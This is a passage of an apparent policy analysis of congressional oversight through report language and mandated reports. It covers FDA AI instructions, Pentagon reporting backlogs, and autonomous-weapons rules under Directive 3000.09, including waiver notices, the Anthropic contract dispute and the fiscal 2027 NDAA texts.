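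For fiscal 2026 the appropriators went back to regular bills with explanatory statements. In the statement for financial services and general government, negotiators again told agencies to comply with the House report unless the statement contradicted it (see Section 2). This restored the old arrangement, but the instructions were still not law.

In a report on the fiscal 2021 bill for Commerce, Justice and science agencies, the House Appropriations Committee warned that if agencies did not respect its wishes, it might write the details into statute. Then "programs, projects, and activities become absolutes", and an agency could move money between them only by getting a new law. This is a real threat, because agencies value the freedom to shift funds. But it is hard to carry out, because the committee has to get each detail past the other chamber and the president. Bolton's finding that committees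 write longer reports when gridlock is high suggests that they often can't do this. The call after the November 2026 midterms for Congress to put limits into the fiscal 2027 bills themselves shows that at least some outsiders no longer trust report language.

### Checking AI instructions for fiscal 2027

On 1 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee filed its report on the fiscal 2027 agriculture bill, which also funds the FDA. The House passed the bill on 4 June. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a law firm blog post, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) count 143 provisions about the FDA in the committee report. Several concern AI, and they range from vague requests to orders with a set date.

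The committee "encourages FDA to utilize AI to the fullest extent appropriate" to speed up its reviews of new products. The FDA could hardly fail to follow this instruction, because it decides what is appropriate. It would also be hard to credit the committee with the result, because the agency was already moving in this direction under Marty Makary, who ran it until earlier in 2026 and often talked about giving reviewers AI tools. An evaluator could count the review offices that use such tools before and after May 2026, but a rise would mostly continue an existing trend.

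The committee also "urges" the agency to set up a formal team of experts on AI in drug development, drawn from across its centres. An evaluator can easily check whether the team has a charter, a named leader and staff. The evaluator should also look for groups that existed before May 2026, since the agency could satisfy the committee by renaming one. The signs in June were not very encouraging. The FDA's chief AI officer had left with Makary, and Newberger and colleagues did not know of a replacement.

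The committee "directs" the FDA to provide a briefing 180 days after the bill becomes law. "Directs" is the strongest of the three verbs, but the briefing is the least demanding of the three requests. A briefing may leave no public record, so an outsider would have to ask committee staff whether it took place and what the agency told them. The highest Section 3 grade it can receive is "document produced".

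In the sentence most relevant to safety, the committee encourages AI but says the FDA must ensure that "all regulatory decisions remain grounded in sound science and statutory authority". It does not say who checks whether the FDA does this. An evaluator could ask the agency for its internal rules on AI summaries of clinical studies, then check in a sample of approvals whether a human reviewer went back to the original data. If reviewers did so more often after the report than before, and none of the FDA's own rules explains the increase, the committee might deserve some credit. This evaluation would require access to the agency's files, which is a reason for the committee to ask for those records in the briefing.

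Newberger and colleagues also point to an instruction in the same report that the FDA is much less likely to want. The committee directs the agency to keep implementing a law that requires plans for enrolling diverse groups of patients in late-stage trials. The administration has been cutting back diversity programmes, and the FDA has removed its draft guidance on those plans from its website. If the agency carries out the AI instructions but neglects this one, the committee's wording will explain little of the difference, because it used a firmer verb for the diversity plans than for most of the AI instructions.

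AI instructions in defence reports need a different search. If appropriators add money for a project, the service's accounting code should show whether the money was paid out, and the evaluator can then ask the programme office what it bought. An instruction that adds no money, such as a direction to explain how the Army tests a targeting model, may have no code to follow, so the search starts with the legislative affairs office's log of replies. The evaluator can then check the programme's test plans from before and after the committee published its report, and the contracts that tell the supplier which tests to run. If the reply to the committee describes a new procedure that appears in neither the plans nor the contracts, the instruction has produced a reply but no documented change in testing.

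## Required reports and briefings

Congress often asks agencies only to report back, and they owe it thousands of reports, notices and briefings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) counted 3,359 such requirements in laws passed in 2017 and 2018. More than half were in two spending acts and two NDAAs.

Since 2008, Pentagon policy has been to respond to requests in committee reports as well as those in statutes. As Section 5 described, the comptroller's list of directives leaves out instructions that come without added money. The legislative affairs office logs requests for reports in a separate system, so they are tracked even when no money is added. A drafter who wants proof that the Pentagon received an unfunded instruction can therefore ask for a report on it.

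### Five kinds of report

| Kind | What Congress learns | What the agency has to find out about itself | What officials may avoid doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time study | How a problem looks to people with access to the agency's files | A lot, if nobody there has examined the question before | Little, because nobody repeats the study |
| Recurring report | Whether something is getting better or worse | The same facts every year or quarter, which means keeping records | Anything that would spoil the next set of figures |
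| Notice of an event | That the event happened, and sometimes why | Almost nothing, because officials already know | The event itself, if Congress would object |
| Certification before an action | That a named official vouches for some condition | Whether the condition holds | Acting before it holds |
| Briefing | How things stand, plus answers to questions | Enough to answer the questions | Little, unless someone takes notes and asks again |

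In a 2017 weather law, for example, Congress told the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to study its system of hazardous-weather warnings and to consult the broadcasters and emergency planners who pass the warnings on. The agency could not complete the study using only its own records.

Recurring reports require agencies to keep count of something. In 2018 Congress ordered the attorney general to state every year, for five years, how many reports of suspicious drug orders the government had received and what it had done about them. Civilian agencies' published inventories of AI uses (Section 9) follow the same pattern.

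Notices work mainly through deterrence. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a duty to notify may discourage officials from doing things that would provoke new legislation. If officials must give notice before acting, the committee also has time to object. Under the 2018 farm law, for example, the agriculture secretary must tell two committees at least 30 days before closing a conservation field office. The notices about autonomous weapons policy discussed in Section 7 depend heavily on deterrence.

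The weak point of a notice requirement is that officials usually decide whether the triggering event has happened. An office that must tell Congress about every "significant" failure of an AI system has a reason to classify failures as minor or to stop looking for them. Committee staff may never find out, because they don't know when to expect a notice.

When a law requires a certification, officials must disclose information before they can act. Under a 2017 sanctions law, for instance, the president may waive or end certain sanctions only after sending Congress specified information. The signature also puts an official's name on the decision, which matters if that official may later have to defend it at a hearing.

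Briefings are the easiest requirement to meet, but Congress can make them specific. After the cargo ship El Faro sank, Congress required the head of the Coast Guard to brief two committees each year from 2018 to 2020 on every action listed in the service's December 2017 memo about the sinking. Committee staff could then ask about each action.

### How many arrive

The Pentagon must submit more reports than any other agency, about 40% of the total according to a 2014 newspaper estimate. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) gives the department's own count of new requirements, which rose from 513 in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020. Kenney and Smith (2023), then officials in the Pentagon's legislative affairs office, wrote *A Report on Reports* in 2019 because Congress had demanded a plan for standardising the department's reports. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, later obtained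 a copy. Of the 1,145 new requirements it lists for fiscal 2019, 786 were for one-time reports with a due date, 105 were for recurring reports and 254 were contingent, meaning that a report is required only if some event occurs.

In the department's backlog, by contrast, about three-quarters of the roughly 4,000 requirements then active were contingent. One-time reports drop off the list once the department delivers them, while a contingent duty can stay on it for decades.

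The overall share of these reports that arrives late is unknown. GAO found that the Pentagon did not track timeliness consistently, and that interest in the figures depended on who was in charge. Contingent reports have no fixed due date. The tracking system also listed some on-time reports as late, because legislative affairs would not close an entry until it had the covering letter.

Some of the delay comes before anyone starts writing. Legislative affairs officials told GAO they took three to six months to find the new requirements and assign them to offices. An office with a 180-day deadline might therefore not be officially notified until halfway through that period, or until the day the report was due. Many offices search the bills themselves to start sooner. Assignments were also often wrong. Three Pentagon bodies said they typically contested at least a tenth of theirs, and one put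 the share at 25% to 50%.

In *Tracking Down the NDAA Reports*, Webert, Reynolds and Anderson (2018) made one of the few counts of how many required reports arrive. In March 2018 they asked committee staff about 13 reports already due under the fiscal 2018 act, and only four had arrived. The missing ones included strategies for North Korea and Syria. The three researchers tracked the reports that would most interest their readers, which often need several agencies to agree, so routine reports probably arrive more often.

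Katherine Yon Ebright, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Federal News Network's *Does the Pentagon skip too many of its congressional reporting duties?* that the Pentagon certainly falls short of those duties, but that it is unclear by how much. Her evidence was indirect. Congress orders the Pentagon to publish some reports, and outside groups that look for them often find nothing. Members of Congress also keep trying to withhold money until particular reports arrive (a method covered in Section 10), and some of those reports are as much as five years overdue.

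The executive branch seems to comply poorly with reporting requirements on the use of force, the subject closest to AI weapons. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Unchecked and Uncooperative*, the White House and the Pentagon have not fully complied with requirements to report on hostilities and sensitive military operations, and have sometimes ignored them. Those requirements are statutory, so compliance with nonbinding report language on the same subjects is unlikely to be better.

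### The law on public posting

Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act as part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA. Agencies must now send the Government Publishing Office (GPO) an electronic copy of each report between 30 and 60 days after submitting it to Congress, and GPO posts it on a public website. A Senate committee had argued for an earlier version of the law in *Senate Report 117-106*, partly because Congress was losing reports when the staff who had received them left. The committee also expected publication to encourage agencies to comply.

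The law covers only reports that a statute requires, so agencies need not post a report that a committee requested in report language. GPO had more than 500 reports online by October 2024 and now has more than 1,000, but this growth doesn't show how many are missing.

The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (July 2026) compared 3,297 requirements, extracted from the official 476-page list that the Clerk of the House publishes, with the 1,057 reports then in GPO's collection. The two records have no common numbering, and matching by legal citation paired only 22% of the posted reports with a requirement. The coalition then had a language model search each agency's requirements for matches and checked its choices against citations and wording, which raised the share to 62%.

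Only 266 of the 3,297 requirements (8%) had even one report in the collection. That isn't a compliance rate, because some duties arise only after events that may not have happened. The law also exempts reports to several committees, and covers other committee reports only if the statute behind them is recent. The coalition tried strict, intermediate and broad readings of the law, and under each one, most of the requirements that plausibly called for posting had no reports in the collection. The collection doesn't show whether an agency never wrote a missing report or sent it to Congress without posting it.

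The official list has gaps as well. The coalition found no matching entry for 395 of the posted reports, including the Education Department's well-known yearly report on the condition of education. The coalition's software at first missed 47 requirements on the list, including all of those for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because six pages were oriented differently from the rest.

Agencies can also end public reports. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Defense News, August 2026) reported that the Pentagon was ending its public reports on weapons testing, and quoted a warning that Congress would have far less information as a result. These reports would have been one of the few places where outsiders could read what the Pentagon's independent testers had found about AI weapons.

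### What research adds

Political scientists have studied hearings far more than reports. In *Keeping tabs on the executive*, Selin and Moore (2023) argue that hearings are only the most visible part of oversight, Congress's review of how the executive branch carries out policy. They compared hearings held by the main House and Senate oversight committees from 1999 to 2021 with two less public activities, the committees' requests for GAO's help and reviews by their own staff. The three followed different patterns, so the number of hearings is a poor measure of how closely Congress is watching.

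Selin and Moore list mandated reports among the common tools of oversight but do not count them. They treat an effect on the agency as a possible result of oversight, not as part of its definition. By that definition, a committee that demands and receives 50 reports has overseen an agency even if the agency does nothing differently.

They also argue that oversight can be a costly signal of the kind Section 2 described, since gathering information takes legislators' time and staff. By this reasoning a reporting requirement is a weak signal, because it takes one sentence to write and the agency does nearly all the work. An official learns more about the committee's interest from what the committee does after the report arrives, such as sending questions or calling a hearing.

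*Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (Richardson 2019) examines who shapes the contents of agency reports to Congress. As at the Commerce Department (Section 5), the president's budget office, OMB, reviews what agencies tell Congress and can shape what committees hear from an agency's experts. Congress has sometimes forbidden this review, and Richardson collected the provisions that do so, known as independent-reporting or "bypass" requirements. Some protect a single report, while others protect an agency's whole budget request or its views on pending bills.

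Richardson argues that Congress should use these provisions much more widely. A subpoena helps only after something has gone wrong and a committee knows what to ask for, whereas a bypass provision gives Congress the experts' views while it is still deciding. Bypass provisions may therefore be the best way to control agency expertise through reports, since the White House can't edit the experts' conclusions first. For AI, this might mean that a laboratory's test results go to a committee and the department's leaders at the same time.

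Even when a bypass provision removes the review, an agency head whom the president can dismiss may soften a report without being told to. Richardson's argument also covers only what Congress would know. The best evidence on whether agencies would then test or buy AI differently comes from individual cases.

### Two reports and what followed

In the fiscal 2016 NDAA, Congress ordered the Pentagon to list every recurring report it still owed under defence authorisation acts going back to 1987. The department did so, and in the next year's act Congress chose which of those reports to keep and set the requirement for any that remained to end after 31 December 2021.

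The causal link is unusually clear because Congress took the reports in the second act from the list it had ordered in the first. Without that list, it could hardly have identified them, since no complete inventory existed. The Pentagon had wanted end dates since the early 2000s but had not gotten them.

The change was modest. It altered what Congress legally required of the Pentagon, which counts as "body or rule created" on the Section 3 scale, but not how the Pentagon operated. It also did not reduce the flow of reports for long. Congress added 87 recurring requirements for fiscal 2018 and 105 for fiscal 2019. The report worked because it was a plain list of facts and its recipients already intended to act on it.

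The other case concerns the Pentagon's late responses to GAO. GAO usually gives the department 30 days to comment on a draft, and late comments had delayed some of its reports to Congress. Congress told GAO to report on the problem every six months for two years. When the first report came out in August 2023, the Pentagon was meeting the deadline only half the time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Delays in Commenting to GAO Slow Publication of Reports* (2023).

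GAO delivered all four reports, but the delays that concerned Congress got worse. In the last report, GAO (2025) found that the average time the Pentagon took to comment grew by about 23% between December 2022 and November 2024.

The delays might have grown even more without the reports. But few cases offer a cleaner measurement, because GAO counted the same thing throughout and the Pentagon didn't have to investigate itself. In the terms of Section 2's model, the chance that somebody would notice a delay was 100%. This made no visible difference because the Pentagon faced no consequence for being late beyond some embarrassment.

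### The case against more reports

The most common complaint is that required reports take up too much staff time. Kenney and Smith describe staff reading more than 4,000 pages of bills and committee reports line by line, because Congress uses over 80 different terms to ask for a report. They call this an "Easter egg hunt", and it took three months for the fiscal 2019 NDAA alone. The subjects can be minor, such as parking at a naval intelligence centre, which appears on a Department of Defense list of items for 2019 and 2020.

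The total cost of these reports is unknown. Since 2011 the Pentagon has printed an estimated cost on the cover of each report, but GAO found that the estimate leaves out the cost of finding, assigning and tracking the requirement and reviewing the draft across the department.

Ebright calls the complaint about searching "preposterous" and says junior staff at the Brennan Center can find the requirements in a defence bill in a week or two. GAO's interviews partly support her. Officials in seven of 11 Pentagon bodies said their searches took days or weeks, although each was looking only for its own share of the requirements. This evidence suggests that the months of delay come more from low priority than from the size of the job.

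A second objection is that nobody reads the reports. Kenney and Smith quote Representative Mike Quigley, who told the Washington Post in 2014 that an incoming report "is stored in the abyss". Ebright accepts that many reports go unread, but says that committee staff do read the ones their members care about and pass on summaries. An unread report may still do some good if the agency had to collect figures that its managers then use, but it can't deter anyone once officials realise that no one reads it.

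The Pentagon has tried to use this objection to decide for itself which reports Congress needs. During a cost-cutting drive in 2011, it labelled many reports unnecessary, and the House Armed Services Committee replied that deciding what was valuable to Congress was not the department's job.

Classified reports reach an even narrower audience. In *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*, Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues find that Congress has built fairly strong reporting rules for counterterrorism and cyber operations, but that the information stays with the committees that receive it. Military AI also falls under several committees. An armed services committee might read a classified annex about a targeting model while the members who oversee the model's intelligence data never see the annex.

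Padding is harder to document, because an agency can fill pages with accurate material that doesn't answer the question. *A Report on Reports* is a fair example. Congress had asked for a plan with a cost estimate and a schedule by 1 March 2019. The Pentagon sent the report on 28 May. It listed 11 reforms, most of them for Congress to carry out, and included neither the cost estimate nor the schedule.

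Yet it had some effect. Its main proposal was for the committees to supply a list of the reports they wanted. By February 2022 the two Armed Services Committees had begun sending the Pentagon spreadsheets of their requirements, which account for about three-quarters of the total. The department moved more slowly. In 2022 GAO recommended that the department consult its own offices about the reporting process and set performance measures. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, but GAO still lists them as open. By February 2026 the Pentagon had not issued the revised instruction that would settle the procedure.

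### Shorter, fewer and with an end date

End dates are the most popular remedy. Requirements in appropriations acts generally lapse with the fiscal year, but many others have no end date. Kenney and Smith wanted any request in report language to expire after a year unless the committee repeated it, because the Pentagon often could not tell whether an old one still applied. But automatic end dates also eliminate useful reports unless someone in Congress notices in time to save them. A yearly report on AI failures might expire just as its figures begin to show a trend.

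A law also requires agencies to identify outdated and duplicate reports, which they can propose abolishing. Kenney and Smith thought this had achieved very little at the Pentagon. In a review of bills to strengthen the process, the Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that OMB would probably keep adjusting agencies' proposals to suit the president's preferences. A president could therefore propose abolishing an embarrassing report by calling it outdated.

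Replacing a written report with a briefing saves drafting and weeks of internal review, and staff can ask questions. The Pentagon proposed letting committees make this substitution without amending the law. But a briefing usually produces no document for GPO to post or for the next year's staff to compare with the new answer. Congress can keep some of the benefit by asking for a few specific figures in writing and a briefing to explain them.

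Ebright advises Congress to ask for less reporting and insist on getting what it asks for. That would improve both the delivery of reports and the attention they get. But each requirement has a sponsor, and members often accept a report in place of a binding rule, so they have little reason to give up their own requirements.

The Pentagon is saving time by using AI to write reports for Congress, according to a news story headed *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*. This could clear a backlog of routine summaries, but it also makes a thin report cheaper to produce. If AI cut the cost of the thin report in the Section 2 example from $500,000 to $50,000, real tests would be the cheaper choice only if the committee's chance of recognising a thin report exceeded 19.5%, up from 15%. Committee staff can use the same tools to compare a new report with last year's, or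 with the test records if they have requested them.

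## Autonomous weapons, from notices to proposed rules in law

Between 2023 and 2025, Congress passed three statutory requirements for the Pentagon to report on Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The Pentagon must supply the information, but none of the requirements restricts which weapons it may build or use. If they have influenced its decisions, it is because officials knew Congress would find out, or because members of Congress acted on what they learned.

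### What the directive requires

The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* that the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 was the first major update. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the directive is meant to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful.

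Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, a person selects the target. The directive's central rule requires the Pentagon to design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

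This rule does not require a person to approve every strike. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the rule as calling for broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander might study an area, conclude that the only vehicles there belong to the enemy, and launch a drone that finds and attacks them by itself. But the directive never clearly defines "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association points out, so two careful officials could disagree about whether the same drone complies.

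The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an approval procedure with two reviews. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The first two must approve it again before it goes into the field, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

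A working group from seven offices, including those of the general counsel and the director of operational testing, advises these officials. The Pentagon created the group in the 2023 revision. Michael Horowitz, an official who worked on that revision, told reporters that the group would gather information for the senior reviewers and that the approval requirements had not changed (Breaking Defense, 2023).

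Any of the reviewing officials can ask to skip the procedure. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may grant a waiver in cases of "urgent military need".

### Three provisions in three years

Congress first asked to be notified of changes to the policy itself. It did so eleven months after the 2023 revision, through a clause in the fiscal 2024 NDAA that DefenseScoop's *Congress wants alerts on any DOD autonomous weapons policy revamps* (2023) described as "tucked into" the bill. In each of the next two defence acts, Congress asked about matters more directly related to the weapons.

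| Provision | What the Pentagon must report | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days of the change |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A list of lethal autonomous weapons that officials approved, rejected, are still reviewing or exempted by waiver, with dates | Every year, from 31 December 2025 to 31 December 2029 |
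| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | A written notice of any waiver, with the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* lists the congressional defence committees as the recipients of the briefing, and the other two provisions name the same committees. The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. According to AGORA, Congress put this requirement into title 10, the permanent body of military law, and also told the Pentagon to include legal reviews in the annual reports.

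Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives the reviews for a drone on 1 March 2027 and troops start using it on 10 March. Under the fiscal 2025 act alone, the committees might not learn of the waiver until 31 December. Section 1061, the newest provision, moves that date to 31 March. The committees could then ask questions much sooner, but troops would already have been using the drone for three weeks.

If the Pentagon expected the waiver to last six months and then extends it in September, section 1061 does not clearly require a second notice, as Basumallik and colleagues point out. Later annual reports might not include waivers from earlier years either, because each report after the first covers only the time since the last one. They recommend that Congress require an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration, and require regular updates on waivers with no end date.

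The Pentagon also decides which weapons count as autonomous. A system that finds and ranks targets can greatly speed up a strike, but if a soldier approves each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and the directive exempts it from the senior reviews, leaving no approval to list or waiver to report. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole kill chain, the steps from detecting a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

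The Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention. The directive's definition uses "select and engage". Because the bill uses "or", a weapon that identifies targets and leaves the rest to a person might also qualify, which could increase the number of systems that Congress hears about.

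It is unclear whether the Pentagon has delivered any of the reports, briefings or notices. The first annual report was due on December 31, 2025. A year earlier, DefenseScoop (2024) found officials "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through the reviews and what the reviewers had decided. Briefings and classified annexes may leave no public record, and a report's absence from GPO's website would be weak evidence that it was never delivered (Section 6).

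An absence of reported waivers would be just as hard to interpret. The Pentagon might have issued none, failed to report one, or categorized its weapons so that none needed a waiver. An evaluator would need the working group's files to tell which had happened.

### Hegseth's memo and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, 22 days after the waiver provision became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy memo that Section 1 quoted on the risks of moving too slowly. The memo includes the line "speed wins". Hegseth also told the department to require its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association took this to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

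Under an "any lawful use" policy, the force of a restraint depends largely on whether it is in a statute. Congress had required by law that it be notified about autonomous weapons, but it had not outlawed any particular use of them. The directive's rule about human judgment was department policy, which the secretary could change. A supplier that wanted a firmer limit had to get it into a contract.

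Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had such limits. In February and March the Pentagon asked it to accept contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against an American technology firm. Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly raised ethical concerns about unchecked government use of AI. The headline refers to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

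The directive was prominent in the dispute, according to Basumallik and colleagues, but none of the three reporting duties appears to have applied. Hegseth's memo did not amend the directive, so no briefing was due. The dispute was about contract terms, which neither the annual list nor the waiver notice covers. Congress had tied the reporting duties to the directive, and the Pentagon was able to change its approach to autonomous weapons in other documents.

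### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The stated aims were to keep pace with advances in AI and ensure that the Pentagon adopts systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

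That wording doesn't show whether Trump wanted a looser directive. A summary of the memorandum by Small Wars Journal (2026) includes safety demands, such as reliable and controllable AI and commanders who stay personally accountable. The memorandum also requires agencies to write contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can waive that penalty for at most a year, and they must report each waiver to the president's science and national security advisers. Section 1061, by contrast, sets no limit on how long a weapon can go without its reviews.

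In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Hegseth had no legal duty to answer, but the letter reached him while the text could still change. The briefing under section 251 would come only after he had changed it.

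The 90 days ran out on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline or has finished the rewrite since, and what a new version says about human judgment, the two reviews or the waiver. If Hegseth signed one on the last day, the committees were due a briefing by 3 October. The yearly review will also make section 251 more useful than its drafters could have expected. The Pentagon had updated the directive only once in the previous decade, but the committees could now get a briefing every year if each review leads to a change.

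### Two committee texts for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 defence bill on the day Trump signed the memorandum, and the Senate committee finished its own on 10 June. The House bill would require an update to the policy, while the Senate bill would write much of the policy into law.

| Subject | House committee text | Senate committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Update the policy, including Directive 3000.09, within a year of enactment | Follow rules set out in the statute |
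| Human role | Preserve existing command responsibility and identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force | Ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Design of the weapon | Mostly for the Pentagon to decide | Human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, and monitoring data for operators |
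| Records | Mostly for the Pentagon to decide | Keep the data and logic behind target selection |
| Reviews and testing | Mostly for the Pentagon to decide | Make the existing reviews law and add testing criteria |

In a print of the House bill's technology provisions, the House Armed Services Committee placed the update in section 1513, right after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. If the bill became law in December 2026, the Pentagon would have until December 2027 to finish the update, more than a year after Trump's deadline and probably after the first yearly review as well.

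An evaluator would therefore have to use Section 3's method for overlapping orders and look for what only the House text requires. The clearest candidate is the duty to set procedures that identify the responsible commanders or operators. If the House text became law and a rewritten directive then added such procedures, it would be fair to credit Congress. A new directive alone would be poor evidence of Congress's influence, because the president had already ordered one.

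#### What the Senate text would make binding

The Senate language largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the committee's bill. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" came from Senator Mark Kelly, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The bill also supports autonomous weapons. Coons and Reed describe its policy as "maximizing autonomy", and the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

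The committee's central standard is as vague as the directive's. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. Writing "appropriate" into law could let the Pentagon define its own legal duty, as could happen with the adopted paragraph about "appropriate testing" imagined in Section 5.

The list of design features is more likely to change practice. An inspector can switch on a drone and see whether the operator can stop it, but can't measure whether a level of judgment is appropriate. The records of target selection would help investigators find out why a weapon attacked the wrong vehicle. On the grades in Section 3, a new paragraph in the directive would count as "body or rule created", and a working stop command in weapons that had none would count as "practice changed".

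The committee gives much of the work of running those checks to the director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to ensure that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for this year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted a cut of that size, it would create a binding test requirement while removing most of the funding for the office that checks compliance.

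The committee's text would also write the directive's standard into law without addressing the existing urgent-need waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether the waiver would survive. On one reading it would not, because a deputy secretary can't waive a statute unless Congress allows it. The Pentagon could reply that Congress knew about the waiver, having required notices of it only months earlier, and would have abolished it explicitly if it had wanted to. Negotiators could resolve the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

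The Senate text is much firmer on nuclear weapons than the "should not" in section 1638. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It omits a ban on AI choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June, so a system could still propose the targets that a president is asked to approve.

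Wilbanks and Ramming Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit senators with real steps but find important gaps in protecting civilians. The committee's language on domestic surveillance, one of the two issues Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over, is less specific than that in the other Democratic proposals. A separate Senate bill would require human judgment but define the use of force as "kinetic", which would leave out cyberattacks.

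Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress chooses detailed rules, it could let them expire after one or two years. The committees would then have to revisit the rules and could correct anything outdated. But an expiring rule is easier to wait out. A contractor whose drone takes four years to develop might reasonably guess that the requirement for manual control will be gone before the drone is finished.

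#### Where the final bill stands

On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released the 4,110-page final text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to meet on it the next day. The Senate, however, wanted to combine the bill with many others, including a stopgap to keep the government funded.

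The House and Senate provisions compared above are committee versions, and negotiators can change or drop either. The House text does have narrower provisions on autonomy, including section 226, on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", and a plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance units. Anyone relying on the broader rules would first need to check the final bill, then the list of dropped provisions in the explanatory statement.

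### Whether the notices restrained anyone

There is no public evidence that the three provisions stopped or delayed an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon adopted "any lawful use" within weeks of the third provision, and Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive while all three were in force. These events show only that the provisions did not restrain top-level policy. They were never well suited to that, because a president who wants a new directive has little reason to fear a briefing about it.

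The waiver notice is the most likely to deter. The Deputy Secretary must approve the waiver, and the department must then explain the decision in writing to committees that also write the defence bill. In the model from Section 2, this makes Congress almost certain to notice a waiver, provided the Pentagon obeys the law. The committees' response is less certain. A Deputy Secretary who expects only a few questions may still approve the waiver, particularly for a weapon that troops say they need.

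Timing weakens all three provisions. The agriculture secretary must warn Congress before closing a conservation office (Section 6), but the Pentagon can waive the review of an autonomous weapon and tell Congress up to 30 days afterwards. Advance notice would be awkward when the need is urgent, but urgency hardly justifies late notice of a change to the directive, since the Pentagon took more than ten years to make the first one.

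If the Pentagon complied, the provisions probably informed Congress to some extent. A first annual report delivered on time would have reached the committees more than five months before they wrote their fiscal 2027 bills, and could have shown them for the first time how many weapons the reviewers had approved or rejected. But the committees could not assume that the list was complete because, according to AGORA, the Secretary decides which periods the first report covers.

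Basumallik and colleagues see the three provisions as Congress building step by step on earlier requirements as an issue becomes more prominent. The sequence fits that description. By June 2026 the committees had dealt with the directive in three successive defence acts, so they were familiar with its reviews and its standard for human judgment, and the Senate text would write both into law.

But the binding proposals can also be explained more simply, as a reaction to the administration's changes to AI policy. The Arms Control Association attributes the wave of Senate bills to unease about those changes, and Coons and Reed introduced theirs three days after Trump's memorandum. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon. If the Senate text had drawn on the notices, it would probably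 deal carefully with waivers, the subject of the latest notice, but it doesn't mention the waiver process.

So the notices may have helped senators with the vocabulary, while Hegseth's memo, the Anthropic dispute and the June memorandum gave them the motive. One could test this by asking committee staff whether they used the annual report in drafting and, if so, which clause it changed.

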